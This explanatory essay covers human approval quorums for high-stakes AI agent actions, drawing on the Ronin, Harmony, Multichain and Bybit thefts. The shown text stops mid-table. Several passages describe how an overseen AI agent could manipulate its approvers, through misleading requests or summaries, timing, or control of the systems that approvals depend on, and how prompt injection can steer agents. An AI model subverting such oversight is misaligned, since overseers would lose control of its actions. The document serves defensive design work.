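# Human approval quorums for high-stakes AI actions, and how to keep the AI system from manipulating them

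## What an approval quorum is and what it is meant to stop

An approval quorum is a rule that an action proceeds only after a set number of named people have each approved it. It is meant to stop one person's mistake or bad faith from causing irreversible harm. Accountants have followed a similar principle since long before computing, called separation of duties, under which the employee who prepares a payment may not also approve it. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes extending to AI agents the two-person rule used for nuclear release, large treasury transfers and changes to the credentials of live computer systems. These agents are programs in which an AI model carries out tasks through tools such as databases, email and payment accounts, and some of the actions they can take with those tools are irreversible.

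Cryptocurrency services have used quorums to guard large sums for years. Thieves emptied several of these services without breaking the cryptography behind the signatures, and public records of the thefts show how quorums fail.

### The agent proposes, people approve, the executor checks

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its computer systems, and the agent proposes deleting a production database, the live one customers depend on, on the grounds that a newer copy has replaced it. If the agent is wrong, the data will be lost. The company therefore requires approval from any two of five designated engineers. This is a 2-of-5 quorum. In general, a k-of-n quorum requires approval from any k of n eligible approvers. The company could use the same arrangement for other high-stakes actions, such as a ten-million-dollar transfer.

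The agent is the overseen system. It writes the request and has no credentials for deleting the database itself. The approvers read the request and accept or refuse it. A separate component, the executor, can delete the database, but does so only after checking that the quorum is met. If the agent can reach the database some other way, the quorum offers no protection, however diligent the five engineers are.

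Schrock requires the executor to check that two different people approved, that neither initiated the request, and that each approval is bound to one exact action, so that consent to deleting a test database cannot count towards deleting the live one. A malformed or missing approval counts as no approval. It also matters that the approvers are people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats an industry warning that agents, unlike employees, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

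### Keys, signatures and shares

Digital signatures let the executor tell an engineer's approval from a forgery. Each approver has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The approver combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits that message and no other. An approver who approves this way is called a signer.

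A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the 7th power to get 128, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 29 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so someone who has only the public numbers cannot feasibly compute the private one.

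Engineers build quorums out of signatures in two ways. One is a multisignature wallet, or multisig, an account that moves funds only when k of n separate keys have signed. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, the account is usually a smart contract. This is a program that runs on the blockchain and acts as the executor, counting the signatures and releasing the money when there are enough.

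A threshold signature divides a single private key into shares. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain the simplest case, which also works with the toy numbers. The private key 7 is split into the shares 2, 4 and 1, one for each of three holders. Each holder raises the message to the power of their share, which gives 4, 16 and 2. The product of these results is 128, which again leaves a remainder of 29. The signature is identical to the ordinary one, and nobody reassembled the key to produce it.

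That example needs all three holders. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a scheme that lets any two of three recover the secret. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line, while one point leaves every height equally possible. For k greater than two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Signing with these shares requires further adjustments, but it still takes at least k holders to sign.

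According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a multisig contract enforces the quorum on the blockchain, whereas threshold signing enforces it before the transaction reaches the blockchain and produces one signature that looks like any single signer's. Brandão and colleagues add that outsiders cannot tell from this signature which key holders took part. If signers have separate keys, they can remain identifiable, which matters when a company needs to know who approved deleting a database. The rule can also require more than a minimum number of signatures, such as one from each of three departments. According to Schrock, a threshold signature proves only that someone combined enough key shares, and is no evidence that different people reviewed the action.

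Both constructions are secure only up to a threshold. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the interaction as secure as long as the number of corrupted parties stays within a set limit. An attacker's chance of exceeding that limit depends on who keeps the keys and where. Key concentration means that one person, company or machine in practice controls several keys that count as separate. For example, at Ronin, the bridge of an online game, the wallet required five signatures, and one office could produce four of them.

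### Bridges and their verifiers

Many of the largest thefts from systems protected by quorums targeted bridges, which are services that lock assets on one blockchain and release matching assets on another when their verifiers confirm the deposit. *The Axie Infinity hack* (White, 2022) compares a bridge to a casino's cash desk, which holds the customer's dollars while the chips circulate. The chips keep their value only while the dollars are there.

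The verifiers are necessary because a blockchain has no access to events on another one. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) points out that somebody has to report those events. If the report is false, the bridge pays out against a deposit that never existed. Some bridges rely on one trusted reporter. Others require a set of validators to agree, which makes a false message harder and costlier to pass, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of bridge hacks. The survey also found that some projects run all of their validators themselves, and for those the added protection depends on how well one organisation keeps its keys separate.

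A bridge therefore has the same parts as the company in the example. The reported deposit is the request, the verifiers are the approvers, and the contract that holds the locked assets is the executor.

### Two ways to lose a seat

Each approver has one vote in the quorum, and an attacker who controls k votes can authorize the action. The attacker can gain a vote either by stealing an approver's key and signing in their name, or by deceiving an honest approver into approving.

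If an approver's key is stolen, the executor cannot tell the resulting signature from a genuine one, even though the approver never saw the request. The remedies are to keep keys on separate devices and at separate premises, and to replace them promptly. If an approver is deceived, the key is still secure, but the approver has signed something other than what they meant to approve. Preventing this requires a reliable view of what the request will do, which better key storage does not provide. Blind signing is approving a request whose real content the approver cannot read or check. Rubber-stamping is approving a request the approver could read but does not examine, a habit that long queues of requests encourage. Both let whoever writes the request control that approver's vote.

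Both kinds of failure have caused large losses. Ahmadvand and colleagues at the Monad Foundation, a blockchain organisation, catalogued 72 bridge hacks from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 of them, attackers captured enough signer keys to approve a release, causing losses of $1.095 billion. In 7 others, they fed the signers a forged event from the other chain, causing losses of $318 million. Bridge signers are commonly servers that sign automatically, so these figures don't measure how easily an engineer at a screen can be fooled. But the forged events show that a verifier can be made to act against the people it serves even when its key is safe.

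A quorum also offers no protection if the executor is faulty. Code bugs account for 43 of the 72 hacks and $1,933 million in losses. At the Wormhole bridge, every signer key stayed safe, but an error in the signature-checking program let the attacker create funds without valid signatures. Ronin's contract, by contrast, worked as written and paid out on five valid signatures of nine, but the attacker could produce all five.

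### When the overseen system is the adversary

A thief who wants to deceive a wallet's signers usually has to break in somewhere before showing them a false request. An AI agent under a quorum already has that access, because writing requests is its job. It describes the action, gives the reasons, and decides when to ask, whether on a quiet afternoon or during an outage. The evidence that the old database is redundant may be a report the agent itself produced. An engineer who has doubts would naturally ask the agent about them.

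An agent can take harmful actions without being malicious. Agents read web pages, emails and files, and an outsider can plant instructions there that the agent then follows, a technique known as prompt injection. Schrock argues for quorums because a compromised or misaligned agent "cannot act alone". That is correct if the executor is sound, but the agent may still be able to obtain the approvals.

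*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists questions for anyone who deploys such systems, and two of them apply directly to approval quorums. The first is whether the authorization of any operation depends on the model's output being truthful about its intent. The paper finds that most current deployments fall short on this point. The second is whether a non-expert who approves a consequential action can understand what authority they are lending. In the database example, if the engineers see only the agent's summary, they may not understand what they are authorizing, and their approval is only about as reliable as the summary.

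According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), oversight depends on whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of an agent's decisions and understand them, and the agent influences both.

Having several approvers helps against this only if they form their judgements separately. Schrock warns that the software that collects approvals could show approvers different versions of the request, and every signature would still be valid. But showing everyone the same version also has a risk, because five engineers who read the same false report may all believe it.

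### What independence is worth

Suppose that each seat fails with probability p, whether by theft or deception, and that the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one seat makes no other failure more or less likely. The chance that at least k of n seats fail, and the wrongful action goes through, is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i seats out of n. If p = 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance that none of five seats fails is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8%. The remaining 8.1% is the failure rate of a 2-of-5 quorum. A single approver would fail 10% of the time, so adding four engineers lowers the failure rate by only 1.9 percentage points. A 5-of-9 quorum fails only 0.09% of the time, about once in 1,100 requests.

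Adding approvers without raising k makes the quorum weaker. A 2-of-9 quorum fails 22.5% of the time, more than twice as often as one approver alone, because the attacker can try nine people and needs only two. Brandão and colleagues observe the same problem with divided keys. Each share is another target, and with a low threshold the divided key can be easier to compromise than a whole one.

The result is also very sensitive to p, which a persuasive system would push up. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the failure rate of the 5-of-9 quorum rises from 0.09% to 9.9%. At p = 0.6 it reaches 73%, and the company would do better with one approver. The formula also covers only one request. A system that can make a hundred requests, each with an independent 0.09% chance of success, would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time.

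The assumption most likely to fail is that approvers fail independently. A common cause is one event or fault that makes several approvers fail together, such as a flaw in a laptop model they share or a false report they all read. Engineers of safety-critical machinery have dealt with this problem for decades, because it can disable a part and its backups together. Punnekkat, in a review at Mälardalen University in Sweden, describes the β-factor model as the de facto method for quantifying the problem, because it is in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The model divides failures into those that affect one component alone and those that affect all components at once.

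The same division works for a quorum. If a common cause compromises every seat with probability c, the failure rate becomes c + (1 − c) × P. With c = 5%, the 5-of-9 quorum fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009 of the time, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the common cause, and adding seats cannot bring the rate below 5%. The 5-of-9 rule was about ninety times safer than 2-of-5 under independence, but it is only two and a half times safer with the common cause.

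### What a higher threshold costs

A quorum can also fail by blocking an action that ought to happen. If n−k+1 approvers refuse or are absent, fewer than k remain to approve it. Blocking an action therefore takes four people in a 2-of-5 quorum but only one in a 5-of-5 quorum. The table applies the same formula to both errors, with a 10% chance that a seat fails and, separately, a 10% chance that an approver is unavailable or wrongly refuses.

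| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent seats | Wrongful approval with a 5% common cause | Refusals or absences that block | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 14.5% | 1 | 10% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 1 | 41% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 5 | 0.09% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to unanimity looks like an enormous gain in the column for independent seats. With a common cause, the gain is less than one percentage point, and two in five legitimate requests fail to get approval. A bare majority of a group of nine does well on both counts, provided the company can find nine people who are competent to judge the request and do not all depend on the same information. Brandão and colleagues caution against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. For example, in their three-share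 signature, two stolen shares reveal nothing about the key, but one silent holder stops all signing.

Ahmadvand and colleagues use their own scale to grade bridges by the share of signers needed to approve a release. A bridge gets the lowest grade if the threshold is half of the signers or fewer, a middle grade if it is more than half but less than two thirds, and the highest grade if it is at least two thirds and no single party can bypass it. A 2-of-5 threshold therefore gets the lowest grade and a 5-of-9 threshold the middle one. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

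Collecting approvals takes time even when everybody eventually agrees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, notes that multi-signature schemes limit an agent's exposure but add delay that may be too long for high-frequency finance. A timelock adds delay deliberately, as a compulsory wait between approval and execution during which the action can still be cancelled. A 48-hour timelock on the database deletion would give the other three engineers two days to notice a mistake.

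The same wait would be harmful if the request were to halt an attack in progress. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore advise bridge operators to keep the keys that move assets separate from the keys that stop the bridge. For the emergency stop, they give a wallet that needs every signer the same middling mark as a single key. They give the top mark only to stops that work automatically or that need at least two signers but fewer than all.

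## Ronin, Harmony and Multichain: many keys in few hands

A 5-of-9 quorum is hard to defeat if nine separate parties hold the nine keys. At Ronin, the bridge of the online game Axie Infinity, one company held four of them and could use a fifth, and a thief emptied the bridge in March 2022. Three months later, thieves robbed Harmony's Horizon bridge, where any two signatures could release the money. After Multichain collapsed in July 2023, its staff disclosed that the servers behind its divided key all ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. The evidence on the three cases is uneven, since Ronin's operator published its own postmortem, but outside analysts supplied much of the public account of Harmony, and nobody has established who took most of Multichain's money.

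### One company with four validators

Sky Mavis, the studio behind Axie Infinity, built Ronin as a separate blockchain for the game. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, over a bridge with nine validators, the servers that confirm deposits and withdrawals. The bridge paid out once five validators had signed, and Sky Mavis ran four of the nine.

On 23 March 2022 an attacker made two withdrawals that together took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token meant to be worth one US dollar. In Fortune, Locke (2022) put the loss at around $622 million. The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* (2022) puts it at $540 million. The quantities stolen are undisputed, and the two valuations imply ether prices of about $3,440 and $2,960.

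Sky Mavis explained the theft a month later in Ronin's *Back to Building*. The company's staff were under constant spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person), and one employee fell for it. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and then its four validators, which left the attacker one signature short of the quorum.

The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation set up to support the game's community. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis standing permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody revoked the permission. In March the attacker, by then inside Sky Mavis's systems, used it to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

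Sky Mavis counted five hacked keys in Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), its notice published the day it discovered the theft. But by the mechanism described there, the attacker did not need to break into Axie DAO, because Sky Mavis's systems could obtain Axie DAO's signatures however carefully Axie DAO guarded its key. Sky Mavis had only wanted help with free transactions for players, yet the access it received was enough to approve a withdrawal of several hundred million dollars.

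How the employee fell victim is less certain. The Block, citing two anonymous people with direct knowledge, reported that people posing as recruiters approached Sky Mavis staff. By its account, one senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews for a job at a company that did not exist, then received a generous offer in a document carrying spyware. Sky Mavis declined to comment on the report. A week after the theft, it had written that all the evidence pointed to social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past technical defences. Social engineering is therefore well supported, but the fake job rests on The Block's two sources. A fake job is at least a plausible method. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the exchange Binance named a fake recruitment process among the causes of a theft about ten times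 the size of Ronin's.

The deception of the Ronin engineer took place well outside the approval process and let an attacker cast other parties' votes. Nobody asked the engineer to approve a withdrawal, so reading withdrawal requests more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

### The odds when one operator holds four keys

The 0.09% failure rate of a 5-of-9 quorum assumes that each of the nine keys fails independently with probability 0.1. Suppose instead that Sky Mavis's four keys all fail together with probability 0.1, and that each of the other five still fails independently with probability 0.1.

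If Sky Mavis fails, the attacker has four votes and needs any one of the remaining five keys. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. If Sky Mavis holds, the attacker needs all five of the others, which happens with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Together:

P = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵) + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 4.1%

That is about 46 times the rate for nine independent keys, although the bridge's contract and threshold are the same. The leftover permission gave an attacker who had taken over Sky Mavis five votes, enough to act without anyone else. This raises the failure rate to 10%, the same as for a single approver.

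The table adds the opposite error, in which a legitimate withdrawal fails to get enough signatures. It assumes that each operator is also unavailable 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | Wrongful approval | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, nine separate operators | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 5-of-9, one operator with four keys | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 5-of-9, one operator with four keys and use of a fifth | 10% | 4.1% |
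| 8-of-9, one operator with four keys | 0.005% | 17% |

Sky Mavis had kept the threshold low to avoid blocked withdrawals. It explained in Ronin's notice that it had chosen five because some validators lagged behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. As the last row of the table shows, this makes wrongful approvals very rare, but any two absent validators can stop a withdrawal, and an outage at Sky Mavis alone would do so. This drawback mattered little during the emergency, because the company had paused the bridge anyway.

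Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause of the attack. Within days it replaced all four of its own, and by the time of the postmortem the network had 11 validators, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Those targets cover only the number of validators, but adding validators improves safety to the extent that other people run the new ones and keep them on other systems. If the network grew to 21 validators with a threshold of 11, and one operator ran nine of them, roughly Sky Mavis's old share, the failure rate under the same assumptions would be 3.4%, hardly better than 4.1%.

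### Six days without an alarm

Sky Mavis found out about the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted in Ronin's postmortem that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The withdrawals were on a public ledger the whole time. But the contract raised no error because the signatures were valid, and apparently none of the validators' operators was checking whether the bridge still held what it owed.

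When the bridge reopened in June 2022, larger withdrawals had to meet stricter requirements. According to Ronin's announcement, an ordinary withdrawal needed signatures from 70% of the validators, and one of $1 million or more needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed human review and a seven-day wait. Smaller withdrawals could not total more than $50 million a day, though an administrator could reset that limit. A separate group of governors would vote on changes to the validators and thresholds, so the keys that approved withdrawals could no longer be used to change the rules for approving them.

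Under this design, the March theft would have fallen under the $10 million tier, and the attacker would have had to get past a human reviewer as well as the validators. The seven-day wait is only one day longer than Sky Mavis took to discover the theft, and the company discovered it only because the money was already gone. A pending withdrawal doesn't prompt customer complaints, so the delay protects the bridge only if somebody is responsible for checking pending withdrawals and has the power to cancel them.

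The wait was much shorter in a July 2026 theft from the bridge of AFX Trade, a derivatives exchange. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хакер украл миллионы без взлома кода благодаря фатальной человеческой глупости*, an attacker used stolen validator keys to produce the five signatures the bridge required. The contract checked the signatures, allowed 200 seconds for objections and then paid out 24.15 million USDC, nearly everything it held. As with Ronin, every signature was valid and the code worked as intended. It is not public who controlled the five keys, so AFX Trade may or may not be another case of key concentration.

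### Harmony: any two signatures

On 23 June 2022 thieves took about $100 million from Horizon, which linked the Harmony blockchain to Ethereum and to Binance's blockchain. All accounts agree that two approvals could release the funds, but they differ on how many keys there were. Mudit Gupta, chief information security officer at the blockchain company Polygon, described the bridge as "essentially a 2 of 5 multi-sig" in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* (Kharif and Shukla, 2022) reports that Xuxian Jiang, who ran the security firm PeckShield and had been contacted by Harmony for support, counted four wallets. For a bridge that held hundreds of millions of dollars, neither arrangement is much of an improvement on a single key. If each key fails independently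 with probability 0.1, a 2-of-4 quorum fails 5.2% of the time and a 2-of-5 quorum 8.1%, compared with 10% for one approver.

Outsiders could see this weakness in advance. In *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*, Haig recounts a public warning from April 2022 by the founder of an investment firm, who posted as Apedev. The bridge then held $330 million, and Apedev wrote that if two of its four signers were compromised, "we're going to see another 9 figure hack". Two approvals were still enough when the bridge was hacked two months later.

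Accounts of how the thieves obtained the keys are mostly inference. Harmony offered no explanation in the first days, and analysts worked backwards from the blockchain transactions. These showed that two of the authorised addresses had approved the transfers, but not how someone else came to control those addresses. Gupta concluded that the attacker had compromised both. CertiK, another security firm, wrote that the attacker had "somehow" gained control of an owner of the wallet.

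Rekt's *Harmony Bridge* repeated speculation that the two keys had been stored unencrypted on internet-connected servers, but stated that the method remained unknown. Halborn, also a security firm, reported however that the stolen keys were encrypted. Encryption may not have made much difference, because a server that signs automatically has to unlock its key to use it, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to use the key too.

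Four years later, Howard (2026), in *Kill Chain*, sorted the public claims by how well anyone could check them. The fraudulent withdrawals are well documented. There were between 11 and 14 transactions, starting shortly after 11:00 UTC. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a label for North Korean hackers, as it had done with Ronin. Harmony's account is the only source for the steps leading up to the theft. According to Harmony, someone was studying the bridge by 2 June, and on 17 June a phishing scheme led at least one software developer to install malware on a laptop. Harmony says the intruders then read staff chats to learn how the bridge worked and gained access to one or more servers. Howard found few technical details to support this account and judged that much of the public story remains incomplete or speculative.

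If Harmony's account is right, deceiving one developer gave the attackers a route to both keys. The two approvals would then not have been independent, and the chance of compromising both would have been closer to the chance of compromising one. But the public record does not establish who ran each signer or whether the signers shared a network. The Harmony attack is therefore firm evidence that a low threshold is dangerous, but weaker evidence about key concentration.

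Harmony noticed the theft sooner than Sky Mavis had, but too late to stop it. According to Rekt, more than 14 hours passed between the first movement of funds and the public announcement. Harmony then halted the bridge and alerted the exchanges where the thieves might try to sell. The thieves took the money in a series of withdrawals, so an alarm on the first might have saved some of the rest if there was enough time between them.

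### Multichain: a divided key on one account

Multichain, which connected many blockchains, used threshold signatures instead of a multisig. Its signing servers, called multi-party computation (MPC) nodes, produced each signature jointly, and users had reason to think that different parties ran them. The claimant in the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* contended that the user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control" (Faizal, 2024).

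In July 2023 the Multichain team published a statement, which Binance carried in full, that gave a very different account. It said Chinese police had taken the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. The team contacted the node operators and learned that their access to the servers no longer worked. All the servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which no one else on the team could enter. Police had confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. Zhaojun had also controlled the company's operating funds and investors' money from the beginning.

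Zhaojun's family logged in to the cloud platform on 4 June, using information stored on a home computer. On 7 July someone transferred users' assets to unknown addresses. Two days later Zhaojun's sister moved the remaining assets in one of the bridge's pools to her own addresses, telling the team she was doing so to preserve them. Police detained her on 13 July, and the team announced that it was shutting down.

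The statement is the company's own and no court has tested it, but there are good reasons to believe the part about the cloud account. It damaged the company by contradicting what Multichain had told its users, and it fits the events. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* put the sister's transfer at about $107 million. If a relative could move that much after logging in from a home computer, then anyone with access to the account could meet the quorum, no matter how many key shares existed or how many were needed to sign.

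The same concentration of control also kept Multichain's team from doing legitimate work. A quorum of independent operators is supposed to survive the loss of one participant, but the team lost the use of its signing servers when police arrested Zhaojun. On 24 May, three days after the arrest, users noticed that some transfers were stuck. The team could not log on to the servers to repair the transfers, and its engineers later had to work from the home computer, on terms set by Zhaojun's family.

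Outsiders had little chance of detecting any of this beforehand, because a threshold signature does not reveal who holds the shares. Multichain's users had to rely on what the company told them, whereas anyone could read Harmony's rule on the blockchain, as Apedev did.

### Who moved Multichain's money

Faizal put the transfers of 7 July at more than $127 million. According to the company's statement, Zhaojun's sister found that someone had logged in to the cloud platform from an internet address in Kunming, a city in southern China, and had moved the funds from there. The company called the transfers abnormal but did not name anyone as responsible.

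Several explanations remain open. Michael Kong, head of the Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain had relied heavily on Multichain, at first dismissed the idea of an inside job and suspected that local police had targeted a wealthy executive. DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions* reported that by 2024 Kong thought police would probably have used a different method, and he could not rule out somebody connected with Multichain. "We are still not exactly sure," he said. An anonymous person familiar with the company denied that the team had planned a theft.

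The Singapore ruling does not settle the question either, although some readers took it as support for the inside-job theory. The Fantom Foundation won by default because Multichain never appeared in court, and the hearing before Faizal was about how much the foundation should receive. The award was about $2.2 million. Faizal noted that the facts came primarily from the claimant and expressly made no finding on whether the two Multichain companies had been involved in diverting the assets.

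According to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025), the US Department of Justice had obtained a warrant to freeze stolen USDC but later told Circle, which issues the token, that it would lift the warrant because it could not identify the hackers either. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy judge ordered Circle to keep three addresses frozen while Multichain's liquidators tried to recover $63 million. No one has proved that hackers were responsible, and a person with a legitimate login could have made the same transfers.

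Which explanation is right makes little difference to the design of a quorum, because a thief, an insider and a police officer with a confiscated laptop would all have needed access to the same single account.

### Counting controllers

The three cases suggest measuring a quorum by its real threshold, the smallest number of people, companies, accounts or machines that could together produce the required approvals without anyone else's cooperation. Ronin required five signatures, but Sky Mavis and any one other validator could supply them, so its real threshold was two. The forgotten permission reduced it to one. Multichain's real threshold was also one, and Harmony's was at most two.

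The company whose AI agent wants to delete a production database could run the same check on its 2-of-5 quorum. Five engineers each have a key, but if one administrator remotely manages all the laptops they use to approve requests, that administrator may be able to produce all five approvals. Anyone who can reset the engineers' passwords may be able to do the same. An intruder who takes over either role gets the whole quorum, much as Ronin's attacker got four validators through one employee.

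With an AI agent, unlike with the bridges, the overseen system may itself be a controller. The agent in the example maintains the company's computer systems, which could easily include the engineers' laptops, the service that checks their logins or the server that stores their keys. In that case the agent is perhaps the only controller that matters, and the quorum depends on the good behaviour of the agent it is supposed to restrain. The company therefore has to remove the agent's credentials for the database and also give it no permissions over anything the approvals depend on.

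To count the parties who control the keys, someone has to find out who administers the devices, who pays for the cloud account and who can restore a lost key. A log of past approvals will not show this, because an intruder's signatures look like anyone else's. They have to check again whenever the answers might have changed, since Ronin's real threshold fell in November 2021 without any change to the bridge's rules.

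### Delegations that expire

Axie DAO's permission stayed in place for about three months after it was needed. Sky Mavis had asked for it under pressure from a surge of users, and once the surge passed, nobody had a pressing reason to remember it. People who run an approval quorum will get similar requests. For example, an engineer going on leave might authorise a colleague to approve in their place, or a team might let the agent skip approval for one kind of action during a busy migration.

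One such delegation can undo a small quorum. Suppose that one engineer in the 2-of-5 group can also cast an absent colleague's vote. Whoever deceives that engineer, or steals their credentials, now has the two approvals the rule requires. With each person failing independently with probability 0.1, the attacker succeeds either through that engineer or by winning two of the other three:

P = 0.1 + 0.9 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) ≈ 12.5%

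That is well above the ordinary quorum's 8.1%, and the company would now be safer with a single approver.

An end date set when the permission was granted would have closed Ronin's gap even if nobody remembered to revoke the permission. A permission may expire while people still need it, but they will notice as soon as they try to use it, and renewing it takes a few minutes. A permission that nobody revoked can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. If Axie DAO's permission had also been limited to the free transactions it was meant for, it would have been useless for withdrawals even though it was still active in March 2022.

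A simpler way to handle absent approvers is to let nobody cast two votes. A 2-of-5 quorum still works with three members away, so the company gains very little by letting a colleague approve for the engineer on leave.

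## Bybit: the signers approved something other than what they saw

Giving the keys to separate people would have stopped the thief at Ronin, but it helps much less when those people all read the same false request. On 21 February 2025, several signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. The request that reached their signing devices instead gave thieves control of the wallet, which they emptied within minutes. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million.

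Bybit's wallet held the exchange's reserves and was not part of a bridge, but its quorum worked the same way. It resembles human approval of AI actions more closely than the bridges do, because its signers were people, not servers, and they decided by looking at a screen.

### How the false request reached the signers

The stolen funds were in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. Bybit refilled its online wallets from it using Safe{Wallet}, a popular multisig product. One signer proposes a transfer on Safe's website, and the others review and sign it there. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that a transfer required three of six signatures.

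Bybit hired two forensic firms, Sygnia and Verichains. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises Sygnia's interim findings. Someone had altered the code of Safe's website in the cloud storage that served it. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine the signers had used for the transaction, but found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Verichains, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), dated the alteration to the afternoon of 19 February, just under 47 hours before the theft.

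The thieves got in through a Safe developer's laptop. Safe's preliminary report dated the compromise to 4 February, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes it as social engineering and says that the attackers then stole temporary credentials for Safe's Amazon cloud account. Some details are missing because the attacker deleted the malware and the laptop's command history.

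The altered website worked normally for other Safe customers, so a Safe employee testing it would have noticed nothing wrong. Sygnia found that the new code acted only on transactions from two addresses, Bybit's wallet and another that probably belonged to the attackers. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the website sent a different request to the signing device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, conclude from the altered code that the website then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put clean code back on the site.

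The substituted request replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the attackers had written, but did not itself move any money. The contract required the same three signatures for this change as for a transfer, and it carried out the replacement because all three were valid. The attackers could then withdraw funds without any signature from Bybit. Curvegrid counted 13 blocks until the wallet was empty, which is about two and a half minutes on Ethereum.

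Forensic investigators traced the intrusion to Safe, Bybit's supplier, which contradicted early accounts. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security firm Trail of Bits published on the day of the theft, had said that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. The correction changes which remedies would have worked. Giving every signer a new laptop that morning would not have helped, because each laptop would have loaded the same altered website. Safe confirmed that a developer's machine had been compromised but maintained that the attack had not affected its frontend, the part of the product that users see. That is hard to reconcile with Sygnia's findings unless Safe meant its original source code and not the website its customers received.

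### What the signing devices showed

The signers had one display that the website could not alter, the screen on their hardware wallets. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds a key and does little else, so malware has few ways in. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, asked publicly how the attackers had got past this step with several signers. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis said that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

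The details would have been hard to verify. Nobody has published a record of what the devices displayed, so Rivas and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group reconstructed it by putting the genuine and substituted requests through common wallets. On a device that supports structured messages, the two requests appear as similar lists of fields filled with long strings of characters. The destination differs, and so does a single digit that makes the wallet run another program's code as if it were its own. On a device without that support, the signer would have had to approve without seeing the fields.

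Even a signer who noticed the digit might have accepted it, because Bybit had approved a legitimate request with the same setting on 14 January. Rivas and colleagues think a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they also expect blind signing and advise companies to plan for it. Blaming the signers for carelessness is only partly fair, because they could have noticed that something was different, but the device did not show that they were giving away control of the wallet.

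### Why three signatures were worth little more than one

All the signers relied on the same website, so one intrusion misled all of them. After that, the only protection was that somebody might notice the difference on a device. Suppose each signer has an independent chance d of noticing. A single approver lets the false request through with probability 1 − d. If the company asks three people and any objection stops the request, it passes only if all three miss the difference, which has probability (1 − d)³. But if an objection only withholds that signer's vote, the attacker can try all six signers and needs only three to miss it.

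| Chance that a signer notices | One approver | Three approvers, any objection stops the request | Any three of six, objections do not stop it |
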